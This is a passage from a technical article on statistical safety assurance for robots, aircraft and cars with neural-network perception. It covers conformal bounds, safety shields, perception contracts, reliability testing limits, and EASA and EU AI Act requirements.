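The pass rate is also an unreliable sign of whether the error rates have changed. If collision courses rose from 25% to 60% of encounters, the pass rate would fall to 51%, even though every error rate in the confusion matrices was still correct. A change that made the network confidently wrong would not affect the pass rate. A monitor of this kind detects that something about the inputs has changed, but an engineer still has to find out whether the errors have changed too.

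To notice that the robot's rate of dangerous errors has doubled from 3.2% to 6.4%, with the same two error probabilities, an engineer would need about 500 labelled collision courses. In the robot's model, the robot is on a collision course in only one look in five, so collecting them would take about 2,500 looks. Until then, nobody would know the robot's true risk. Calinescu and colleagues mention safe reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial while avoiding unsafe states, as a possible way to gather the new data.

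A monitor that detects the change can at least switch the system to a mode that doesn't depend on the old error rates. For example, the robot can wait whenever another agent is nearby. In the simplified model, this avoids every collision but increases the time per waypoint from 14 to 30 time units. It works only if the robot can still detect nearby agents, and the model assumes that it always can. An aircraft can stop on the taxiway, but a car at motorway speed has no equally simple option, so its engineers also need evidence that it can stop safely while its perception is unreliable.

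## Can a safety claim rest on error bounds instead of error rates?

A robot that waits whenever another agent is nearby does not need its network's error rates, but it loses most of the benefit of the network. Several methods keep the network and replace the table of error rates with a limit, either on the size of the network's errors or on the answers it may give. Conformal prediction derives the limit from held-out data. Other methods start from the controller and calculate how wrong a reading can be before the system becomes unsafe.

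### How conformal prediction sets a bound

Suppose an engineer has N labelled inputs that played no part in training. For each one, the engineer computes a score that measures the network's error, such as the distance in metres between the estimated and the true position, and then sorts the scores. To get a bound that fails with probability at most α, the engineer takes the score at rank

⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

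counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 scores and α = 0.05, this is the 95th smallest.

The method assumes that the new input is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 scores is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. The new score then has the same chance of taking each of the 100 ranks, so it is no larger than the 95th smallest old score with probability at least 95%. This holds for any network and any distribution of errors.

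For a classifier, the score can be one minus the network's confidence in the true class. If the bound is 0.9, the engineer replaces the network's single answer with a prediction set, which contains every class with a confidence of at least 0.1. The set usually contains one class for a clear image and several for an ambiguous one.

*On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) describes this coverage as marginal, meaning the 95% is an average over all inputs. Coverage can therefore be lower for a dangerous group. In the waypoint robot's model, 25% of nearby agents are on a collision course. Prediction sets with 95% coverage on that mix could omit the true answer for one collision course in five (0.05 / 0.25) if they included it for every harmless encounter. This would be about twice the network's measured miss rate of 9.5%. The engineer can prevent this imbalance by calibrating each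 true class separately.

The 95% is also an average over the calibration datasets that the engineer might have collected. With 99 scores, there is a 2.5% chance that the bound covers less than 90% of new inputs. Larger calibration datasets make this much less likely.

### From single readings to a whole run

If readings were independent, a bound with 95% coverage would hold for all 100 readings in a run only 0.6% of the time. To limit the total risk to 5% with the union bound, the engineer needs α = 0.05 / 100 = 0.0005 at each step. The rank in the formula can't exceed N, so each step needs at least 1/α − 1 = 1,999 scores. There is no finite bound with fewer scores, and with exactly 1,999 the bound is the largest error in the data, so one bad image can determine it.

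Scoring complete runs takes much less data. If each run's score is its largest error, α applies to the whole run, and 19 runs are enough for 95% coverage. Errors may persist from one reading to the next within a run, because only the runs have to be exchangeable. But with 19 runs, the bound is the largest error in any of them, and it applies at every moment of a new run, including the easy parts.

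Geng, Waite and colleagues reduce this waste in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* by using a different bound for each part of the state space:

1. They divide the state space into M regions and give each region a share αᵢ of the total risk α.
2. For each run, they record the largest error that occurs while the system is in region i. Conformal prediction turns these scores into a bound ηᵢ.
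3. They apply reachability analysis, which computes for each time step a set containing every state the system could reach if the error in region i never exceeds ηᵢ.

A real run can leave the computed sets only if an error exceeds its bound. The probability of that is at most α₁ + … + α_M = α, so the guarantee covers the whole run. If a 5% risk is split equally among seven regions, at least 139 runs must pass through each region. Splitting the same risk equally among 100 separate steps would require at least 1,999 runs.

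A genetic algorithm chooses the regions and the shares of risk using a separate set of runs, so the choice doesn't bias the bounds. The comparison method, which Cleaveland, Lee, Pappas and Lindemann published in 2024, gives each time step its own bound and weights the steps to keep the bounds tight. The table shows the results with the smallest sets for each method, at a target of 95%.

| | Mountain car | Model racing car |
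|---|---|---|
| Length of a run | 90 steps | 50 steps (5 seconds) |
| Runs used to choose regions | 500 | 1,000 |
| Runs used to set bounds | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Number of regions | 7 | 9 |
| Total size of the sets, bounds by region | 4.36 | 2.456 m² |
| Total size of the sets, bounds by time | 5.51 | 2.469 m² |
| Test runs within the bounds by region | 95.2% | 97.5% |
| Computing time, by region and by time | 256 and 48 hours | 213 and 196 hours |

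For the mountain car, the sets are 21% smaller but take five times as long to compute. With only two regions, they are considerably larger than the sets from the time-based method. For the racing car, which drives around one corner, the sizes differ by only half a percent. Geng and colleagues also report that, with probability at least 95%, the car stays at least 20.95 centimetres from the walls, compared with 19.99 centimetres for the best time-based result.

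Much of the computing time in the racing car analysis comes from the car's controller, which always steers fully left or fully right. When the error bound allows either direction, the analysis has to follow both as separate branches, and the number of branches grows quickly. Geng and colleagues limit it by merging similar branches. A limit of 100 branches gives the same distance from the wall as a limit of 300, in about half the time, but a limit of 25 reduces the distance to 9 centimetres.

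The paper describes the mountain car experiment as a test under distribution shift because the network was trained on sharp images and run on blurred ones. But the runs used to set the bounds had the same blur as the test runs. The experiment therefore shows that the method can handle a network poorly suited to its conditions, provided the calibration data come from those conditions.

A simpler method is to count crashes in the same data. If none of the 1,000 runs that set the racing car's bounds hit a wall, the 3/n rule would put the crash probability below 0.3% with 95% confidence, which is a much stronger claim than 5%. Unlike a crash count, the reachable sets also show how much distance remains between the car and the wall, and where the car comes closest. An engineer can also repeat the analysis for a changed controller without driving new runs, but only by assuming that the errors in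 each region stay the same. The theorem doesn't cover this because it requires runs with the changed controller.

### A shield for uncertain readings

A shield is a filter that blocks unsafe actions while the system operates. Most shields assume that the system knows its true state. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*. Their team includes several developers of DeepDECS and of the TaxiNet analysis.

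The first step is to build a shield that assumes perfect perception. For each state and action, a model checker computes the lowest achievable probability of failure within five steps after that action. The shield allows the action if this probability is at most a threshold λ. During operation, the conformal classifier gives a set of possible states, and the shield allows only the actions it would allow in all of them. If no action qualifies, the system needs a fallback, such as stopping or alerting a person.

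Scarbro and colleagues prove a limit on the failure probability for perfect perception. If the system starts in a safe state and never gets stuck, it fails within n steps with probability at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

With λ = 0.1, the strictest value in their experiments, this gives a limit of 41% for 5 steps and 96% for 30. The limit is valid, but it is almost useless for a long run.

For a single step with imperfect perception, they would like to guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − α, an action the shield allows would keep the failure probability below λ if perception were perfect from then on. They leave the proof to future work because the shield changes the system's actions and therefore the images it sees, so the calibration images don't come from the distribution the shielded system would meet. They suggest collecting new images with the shielded system and repeating the calibration,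 but they don't test whether this process converges. They also leave a guarantee for a whole run with imperfect perception to future work. Even with 99.5% coverage at every step, up to 15% of 30-step runs could contain a set that leaves out the true state.

Scarbro and colleagues return to a table of error rates to measure how safe the shielded system is. They simulated a small wheeled robot on a taxiway and collected 5,500 images, using 15% for calibration and another 15% for testing. The table is a confusion matrix with the usual 15 rows, but each column is a possible prediction set instead of a single answer. PRISM then computes the probabilities of failing, getting stuck and succeeding over runs of up to 30 steps.

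Higher coverage produced larger prediction sets, so the robot failed less often but got stuck more often. With 95% coverage, the shielded robot could complete more runs than a robot whose shield used the network's single answers. With 99% or 99.5%, it completed fewer, and some of the drop in failures came from runs that ended early because the robot got stuck. The results come from 825 test images, an average of 55 per true state. A prediction set that never appeared in 55 images could still have a probability of about 5%.

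### How much error can the controller tolerate?

An engineer can start from the safety requirement instead of measuring the errors first. The engineer calculates which readings would keep the system safe, then tests how often the network's readings are among them. The requirement that the network produce such readings is called a perception contract.

Suppose a car is x metres from the centre of its lane, its network estimates this distance as z, and the controller moves the car to x − 0.5z. The safety requirement could be that the car never moves further from the centre, or that it stays within 2 metres of it.

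| True position x | Safe readings if the distance must not grow | Safe readings if the car must stay within 2 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0 only | −4 to 4 m |
| 0.1 m | 0 to 0.4 m | −3.8 to 4.2 m |
| 1 m | 0 to 4 m | −2 to 6 m |
| 2 m | 0 to 8 m | 0 to 8 m |

Both requirements keep the car in its lane, but the first demands a perfect reading at the centre, where the car is safest.

Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, automated this kind of calculation for a simulated electric car that finds its lane with a network called LaneNet. They divided the car's position and heading into up to 160 cells. In each cell, linear regression gives the network's typical output, A z* + b, for a true value z*. An optimisation program then finds the distance from this typical output to the nearest output that would make the controller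 break the requirement. Any output closer than this safe radius r is acceptable:

‖z − (A z* + b)‖ ≤ r

The regression allows for a consistently biased network because the circle of acceptable outputs is centered on the network's usual answer instead of the true one. The result also translates directly into conditions in the controller's code, which the tool CBMC used to check that the actual C program meets the requirement whenever the network's outputs stay within the radius.

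Hsieh and colleagues then measured the share of real outputs within the radius, which they call precision. With the smallest cells, precision exceeded 90% in several places but was close to zero in a band of cells that included the centre of the lane. They required that a combined error in position and heading never grow, so the safe radius shrinks to zero where that error is already zero, as in the first row of the table above. When they tried two other definitions of the error, the band of low precision moved or shrank to a spot, as this explanation predicts. A robot that drives between rows of corn showed the same pattern. Low precision can therefore result from an overly strict requirement rather than a dangerous network.

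Hsieh and colleagues warn against treating high precision as the probability that the system is safe, because they spread the test images evenly over each cell, and images in operation may be distributed differently. Precision also applies to single readings. If each reading independently has a 90% chance of being acceptable, all 20 readings in a short run will be acceptable only 12% of the time. The proof doesn't cover the other 88% of runs, though they may still be safe.

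The work appeared in a journal in 2022, and Scarbro and colleagues later criticised it for measuring precision without a formal bound on the measurement. An engineer could add such a bound with the confidence intervals described earlier, but it is harder to get from the precision of single readings to a claim about a whole run.

### Deriving conditions without any data

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) takes the idea further by leaving the network out of the analysis. It models only TaxiNet's controller and the aircraft's movement, and lets the estimates take any value at any time. An algorithm marks the sequences of estimates that could lead to a failure, works backwards to the last point where a different estimate would have prevented it, and removes the marked sequences. The remaining sequences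 form the weakest assumption, meaning that it rules out no network that would keep the aircraft safe.

Their smallest example has three positions (left, centre and right) and three headings. The aircraft starts in the centre, pointing straight, where any of the nine possible estimates is safe. If the first estimate makes the controller turn right, the aircraft ends up on the right, pointing right, and only a left turn keeps it on the taxiway. Three estimates lead to a left turn: in the centre pointing right, on the right pointing straight, and on the right pointing right.

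All three of these answers are safe, though only one is correct. In the paper's probabilities, which treat position and heading errors as independent, the network gives the correct answer for this state 31% of the time and a safe answer 74% of the time. Păsăreanu and colleagues extract such conditions automatically, and engineers can test a network against them using individual labelled images. According to the paper, the industrial partner was using them to help define requirements for the network.

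A version of the assumption that refers only to estimates can also serve as a monitor during operation. The monitor checks each new estimate and aborts if the sequence of estimates is no longer acceptable. Within the model, this guarantees that the aircraft never fails, however bad the camera or the network is, and it requires no test data.

The drawback is aborted runs, whose number depends on the network's error rates. Păsăreanu and colleagues used TaxiNet's confusion matrices to calculate the probability of an abort, which approached 1 as runs became longer but rose much more slowly for a more accurate network. With the printed probabilities, the chance of an abort within the first two readings is 7.7%, far above the earlier two-step failure probability of 0.98%, because with only three positions a single turn takes the aircraft from the centre to the edge.

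In this example, the monitor aborts exactly when the next command would cause a failure, so it replaces every failure with an abort of the same probability. It can do this because its seven states match the seven combinations of position and heading that the aircraft can reach. The modeled aircraft starts in a known place and always responds to a command in the same way, so the monitor can track its true state from the commands, without the camera.

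A real aircraft drifts in the wind and its wheels slip, so the monitor would soon lose track of it. Scarbro and colleagues, for example, give each command a small probability of going wrong. An analyst can include such effects in the assumption, but the assumption then excludes more sequences. In the worst case it excludes all of them, which Păsăreanu and colleagues note can happen when the monitor receives only the estimates.

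The method scales well with the number of possible answers. For 303 answers, the monitor had 301 states and took 82 seconds to generate. Later work by members of the same team used probabilities again, in the scenario method of Watson and colleagues and in the conformal shield, which filters the controller's actions instead of the network's answers.

### Comparing the guarantees

The methods use the same kinds of data, but they support quite different claims.

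| Method | Data needed | What must be true | Claim | If an error exceeds the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of error rates with confidence intervals | Labelled readings for every true state | Readings are independent and representative of each state | Range for the probability of failure in a run | The model includes the error and its consequences |
| Prediction sets with a shield | Labelled readings | Readings are exchangeable with those in shielded operation | True state is in the set for a chosen share of readings | The shield may allow an unsafe action |
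| Conformal bounds with reachability analysis | Complete runs with the same controller | Runs are exchangeable with future runs | Whole run stays within the computed sets with a chosen probability | The system may leave the sets, with unknown consequences |
| Safe radius for each cell | Labelled readings in every cell | Test readings match those in operation | System is safe while every reading is within the radius | The system may or may not fail |
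| Monitor on the sequence of estimates | None for safety, labelled readings for the abort rate | Model of the controller and dynamics is correct | No failure within the model | The system aborts |

Unlike error rates, bounds on whole runs remain valid when errors persist. They also need only a few numbers. The racing car's analysis uses nine bounds, whereas a joint table for TaxiNet has 225 entries.

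The disadvantage of using a bound is that the analysis must treat every error within it as possible at every step. More than 5% of TaxiNet's readings for rightward headings are wrong by at least 23.3 degrees, so any bound that covers 95% of these readings must be at least that large. A worst-case analysis would assume that an error of that size could push the aircraft further right at every step, so it could not rule out a heading failure within two steps, even though the table of error rates gives this failure a probability of 0.98%.

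Error bounds work best for systems whose errors are small compared with their safety margins. When a network sometimes makes very large errors, the safety argument depends on how rare those errors are, and the engineer needs error rates or a way to detect them during operation.

### Combining bounds and rates

*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) tries to make bounds less pessimistic for robots that infer what people around them intend to do. It verifies a safety filter only in the region where this inference should be reliable, so rare inference failures don't count as faults of the filter. In a simulation with a vehicle and a pedestrian, the filter blocked fewer actions than one verified with standard conformal prediction. The complete safety case also needs evidence of how often the robot leaves the reliable region.

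*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) applies conformal bounds to a different source of error, a learned model of the system's dynamics. The bounds cover whole runs, and a neural-network verifier checks the possible states at each time step separately. This could help where the equations of motion are unknown, since the other methods in this section assume they are known.

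*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) comes closest to joining the two approaches. It puts confidence intervals around the perception error rates and uses them to build a shield that works during operation. The guarantee has the same two layers as that of an interval Markov model. Because a POMDP also takes earlier readings into account, a single wrong reading need not cause the shield to err. But the model assumes that each reading depends only on the current state. If glare causes the same mistake ten times in a row and the state doesn't include glare, the shield would count the readings as ten independent pieces of evidence for the wrong position.

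## What can the resulting number carry in a safety case?

A failure probability is one piece of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument starts from a broad claim, such as "the robot is acceptably safe in this warehouse", and divides it into narrower claims until there is evidence for each one. A failure probability from a model checker supports one of these narrower claims, and the conditions under which it holds need their own evidence.

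### The full claim

The general claim is that, if certain conditions hold, the probability of failure is below p with confidence c. For the simplified robot that continues only after a passed "no collision course" answer, p is 0.014 per waypoint and c is 95%. The confidence level covers only chance variation in the test data, listed in the first row of this table.

| Condition | Evidence that can support it | Does the calculation check it? |
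|---|---|---|
| The measured error rates are close to the true rates for data of this kind | Enough independent labelled readings | Yes, with confidence intervals |
| Test readings for each true state resemble those in operation | Records of how, where and when engineers collected the data | No |
| Errors follow one another as the model assumes | Labelled video and complete runs | No |
| The true states occur as often as in the model | Logs of earlier journeys | No |
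| The labels are correct | A separate measurement of the true state | No |
| The controller and the vehicle behave as modelled | Proofs about the code, tests on a track | No |
| The network in service is the one the engineers tested | Version records, tests on the final hardware | No |
| The modelled failures include all the relevant dangers | Hazard analysis | No |

Label errors matter more as the claimed error rate falls. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, even a perfect network appears to make one error in 1,000 readings, so the data can't support a claimed error rate of one in 10,000. The network may also change between testing and service, for example when engineers round its parameters to run it on a smaller computer. The last row matters for TaxiNet, whose model contains no other aircraft, so the failure probability calculated from it does not cover collisions with them.

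Doubt about the conditions limits how strong the claim can be. Suppose an engineer is 95% sure that all the conditions hold. If we set the confidence level aside and assume a collision whenever a condition fails, the robot passes a waypoint safely with probability at least 0.95 × 0.986 = 0.94, which is above the required 0.9. But if the target were one failure in a billion, the same engineer could claim only that the failure probability is at most about 5%. Reducing p further would not help, because almost all of the remaining risk comes from doubt about the conditions.

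### How much testing would a direct demonstration take?

The robot's target is modest because Calinescu and colleagues assume that its collisions are not catastrophic. Life-critical systems have had to meet much stricter targets. In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA put the usual requirement at a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for a mission of 1 to 10 hours, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They wrote about ordinary software, but they treated the program as a black box that gives right or wrong answers, so their argument also applies to a neural network.

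With a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per 10-hour mission, the average time to the first failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.1 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years. Under the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that the system meets the target takes three times as long, and no failures can occur during that time.

Butler and Finelli also convert the requirement into a rate per input. If the program receives K inputs per hour and each causes a failure with probability p, the probability of failure within t hours is

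1 − (1 − p)^(Kt)

At 10 inputs per second, a 10-hour mission has 360,000 inputs, so p must be at most 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵. For a camera system in which any wrong answer caused an accident, demonstrating this would require about 10¹⁵ independent images without an error, roughly 100 billion times the size of the TaxiNet dataset. Processing them at 1,000 images per second would take 34,000 years, in addition to the time needed to collect and label them.

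The same arithmetic applies to cars. To support a limit of, say, one fatal crash per 100 million kilometres, a fleet would have to drive 300 million kilometres without a fatal crash, and it might have to start again after a new version of the software.

Testing can demonstrate less demanding targets. Butler and Finelli call a failure rate between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷ per hour "moderate reliability". Demonstrating a limit of 10⁻³ per hour takes 3,000 hours without a failure, and a limit of 10⁻⁵ takes 300,000 hours, which a fleet of 100 vehicles in continuous operation would complete in about four months.

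### Multiplying small probabilities

A wrong reading rarely causes an accident by itself, so a model of the whole system can support a lower failure probability than the raw data could. For example, suppose an encounter involves three readings and ends in an accident only if all three are wrong. If the target is one accident in a billion encounters, demonstrating it directly would take 3 billion encounters without an accident. But if the errors are independent, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 per reading is enough, and 3,000 readings without an error would support that rate.

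The model reduces the amount of data needed by a factor of a million, entirely because it assumes that errors are independent. If each error is instead followed by another with probability one half, the accident rate is 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in 4,000 encounters.

Checking the assumption brings back the original problem of needing too much data. To show that a third error follows two others at most one time in 1,000, an engineer needs about 3,000 cases in which the first two readings were wrong. If errors are independent, such a case occurs once in a million encounters, so collecting 3,000 of them takes about 3 billion encounters.

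Butler and Finelli make this argument about redundant software, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the system takes a majority vote. Suppose three versions each fail on one input in a million, and the system runs once per second. If the failures are independent, the probability that at least two versions fail on the same input within an hour is about 10⁻⁸. Without assuming independence, the probability could be anywhere from 0 to about 10⁻².

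A short test can easily miss the difference. In one of their examples, each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed the versions fail independently would claim a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, more than 300 times too low.

There is also experimental evidence against the independence assumption. Butler and Finelli describe a study by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of the inputs, and versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Such experiments can refute independence only for fairly unreliable programs. Very reliable programs produce too few joint failures to count, so experiments can't confirm that they fail independently.

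When two neural networks process images with the same glare, their errors are probably even less independent than those of two programs written by separate teams, especially if the networks were trained on the same images. A camera and a laser scanner share fewer causes of error, though fog may affect both. An engineer who can't measure how often both sensors fail together can still use the better sensor's error rate as an upper limit, but then the second sensor does not strengthen the claim.

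### Repairs, prior evidence and fail-safe modes

Developers correct the errors they find, so the final version should fail less often than earlier versions did in testing. Reliability growth models predict the improvement by extrapolating from earlier repairs. Butler and Finelli fitted one to a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as developers removed six bugs. The model predicted that this probability would fall to 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ after 23 repairs, but finding the last of these bugs would take 340,000 years of testing. Retraining a network is less predictable than repairing a bug, because it can introduce new errors on images that the old network got right.

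Prior evidence, such as experience with similar systems, can be expressed in equivalent hours of testing. If an analyst begins by treating every failure rate as equally plausible and the system then runs for t hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another s hours without failing is

t / (t + s)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has only an even chance of surviving the next 1,000 and about a 1% chance of failing in a 10-hour mission. Reducing that probability to 10⁻⁹ takes 10¹⁰ hours without a failure. An analyst who claims 10⁻⁹ after only 1,000 hours of tests is relying on a prior equivalent to nearly all of those 10¹⁰ hours, so the tests barely affect the result.

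Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, also concludes that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be claimed with scientific justification. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for systems at its most demanding safety level, but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

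A fail-safe mode can lower the reliability required of the network. Suppose dangerous errors occur in one reading in 1,000 and a monitor catches 99% of them, leaving one uncaught error per 100,000 readings. To show that the monitor misses at most 1%, engineers need to test it on about 300 dangerous errors and have it catch them all. If the errors arise naturally, collecting that many takes about 300,000 readings, as many as testing the final rate directly. The monitor reduces the testing needed only if engineers can produce realistic errors on purpose, for example by putting dirt on the lens.

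It is more effective to design the system so that a perception error can't cause a catastrophe. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler recommend that life-critical systems have few interacting components and simple interactions between failures, so that engineers can analyse their reliability. One way to follow this advice is to make a robot too light and slow to injure anyone. Errors by its network can then cause only damage and delays, for which a limit of one failure in 100 or 1,000 may be acceptable. A table of error rates can support such a limit.

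The claim can also cover just one function. An engineer might use the table to show how rarely a taxiing system steers off the centre line in daylight, and rely on the pilot and air traffic control to prevent collisions. The safety case then has to show that the pilot can notice a mistake and take over in time.

### What aviation guidance asks of test data

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published some of the most detailed guidance on learned components. Its examples include a camera-based landing aid and automatic taxiing, as AIN (2024) reported. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, sets objectives for the whole development process, several of which concern test data:

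- Test data should be separate from the training and validation data, with no data point in common.
- They should ideally be real, with synthetic data where appropriate, for instance at the limits of what the aircraft can do.
- The developer should measure the final performance on the test data and pass the result to the safety assessment.
- If poor test results lead to changes in the network or its data, the developer may need a new independent test dataset.

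Two neighbouring frames of a video are different data points, so a developer could meet the first objective as literally worded and still have the leakage described earlier. Meeting the last objective can take a lot of data for claims about rare errors. If a claim needs 30,000 collision courses, each failed attempt could mean collecting another 30,000.

EASA also asks for a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse the network may perform in operation than in development. The concept paper gives an example based on the VC dimension d, a measure of how many different patterns a family of models can fit. With n training examples and a probability δ that the bound fails, the difference is less than

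√((d × log(2n/d) + log(1/δ)) / n)

Suppose a network as small as the robot's has d = 1,000, close to its number of parameters, and was trained on 16,000 examples. With δ = 0.05, the bound is 47 percentage points, which is useless when the dangerous error rate is 3%. Reducing the bound to one percentage point would take about 124 million examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large for neural networks.

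The concept paper's alternative is to derive a bound from the test data. This bound doesn't depend on the network's complexity, but it requires a large test dataset. For example, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of one percentage point with about 18,000 independent test inputs. The confidence intervals in the earlier sections are bounds of this kind. Both they and the bound based on VC dimension hold only if the data are representative.

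EASA expects formal methods to be promising for robustness but describes them as limited to local evaluations for now. Robustness proofs do have this limit, but a safety assessment needs a probability for the whole system, which a perception abstraction can help supply. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that their approach could help fill a gap in the quantitative evaluation of AI for certification. Their study demonstrates the method but does not show that the aircraft is safe, because it gives confidence intervals for only three control steps and the failure probability is high.

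EASA's guidance also calls for evidence about the operational design domain that an average can't provide. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a requirement to demonstrate complete coverage of the domain, with proof that there are no critical gaps. A safety case needs both an average and evidence of coverage, because one test image for each combination of conditions provides almost no information about error rates.

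According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), EASA doesn't specify the tools and processes for meeting these objectives. A developer could therefore offer a probabilistic model as part of the evidence, but can't be sure in advance that EASA would accept it.

The rules are still developing. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the specifications cover systems that assist people or work with them, and a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to the separate areas of aviation. A draft Issue 03 of the concept paper, published in June 2026 and open for comment until 12 August, extends the guidance to advanced automation, in which the human user may be absent (EASA, 2026).

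In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests questions for regulators to ask developers. These include what risk the system introduces, how the evidence connects to the safety assessment, how the developer made the datasets representative, and how the operator will detect data drift after deployment. Error rates and a system model help answer the first two questions. The last two concern assumptions behind the calculation.

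For road vehicles, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system's design or performance is inadequate for the situation, as with many perception errors. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in these vehicles. The University of York's AMLAS guidance explains how to build a safety case for a machine-learning component in any kind of autonomous system.

### When the EU AI Act applies

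Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the test data of high-risk AI systems to be "sufficiently representative", but this requirement does not apply directly to most of the machines discussed here. Section B of the Act's Annex I lists EU product laws, including those on motor vehicles and civil aviation. Under Article 2, only a few of the Act's provisions apply to high-risk systems in products covered by Section B, and Article 10 is not among them, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

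Machinery, which can include robots, used to be in Section A, where the Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply directly. Cooley, a law firm, explains that the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on 24 July 2026, moved the machinery law to Section B because developers could otherwise have faced two overlapping sets of duties. A warehouse robot that counts as machinery is now in a similar position to a car or an aircraft.

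The high-risk requirements apply from 2 August 2028 to the products that remain in Section A, such as lifts and toys, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education.

The Act's data requirements can still affect aircraft indirectly. EASA's proposed specifications respond to the part of the Act that contains Article 10, so aviation rules may impose a similar duty. The timetable depends on EASA and the EU's lawmakers.

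The phrase "sufficiently representative" sets no numerical limit, but a system model can help an engineer choose one. Suppose some of the robot's collision courses in operation are of a kind missing from the test data, and in the worst case the robot collides on all of them. With the measured rates for everything else, it would still pass a waypoint safely with probability at least 0.9 if up to 28% of collision courses were of the missing kind. If the required probability were 0.98, the limit would be 2.5%. The same dataset could therefore be representative enough for one requirement but not the other.
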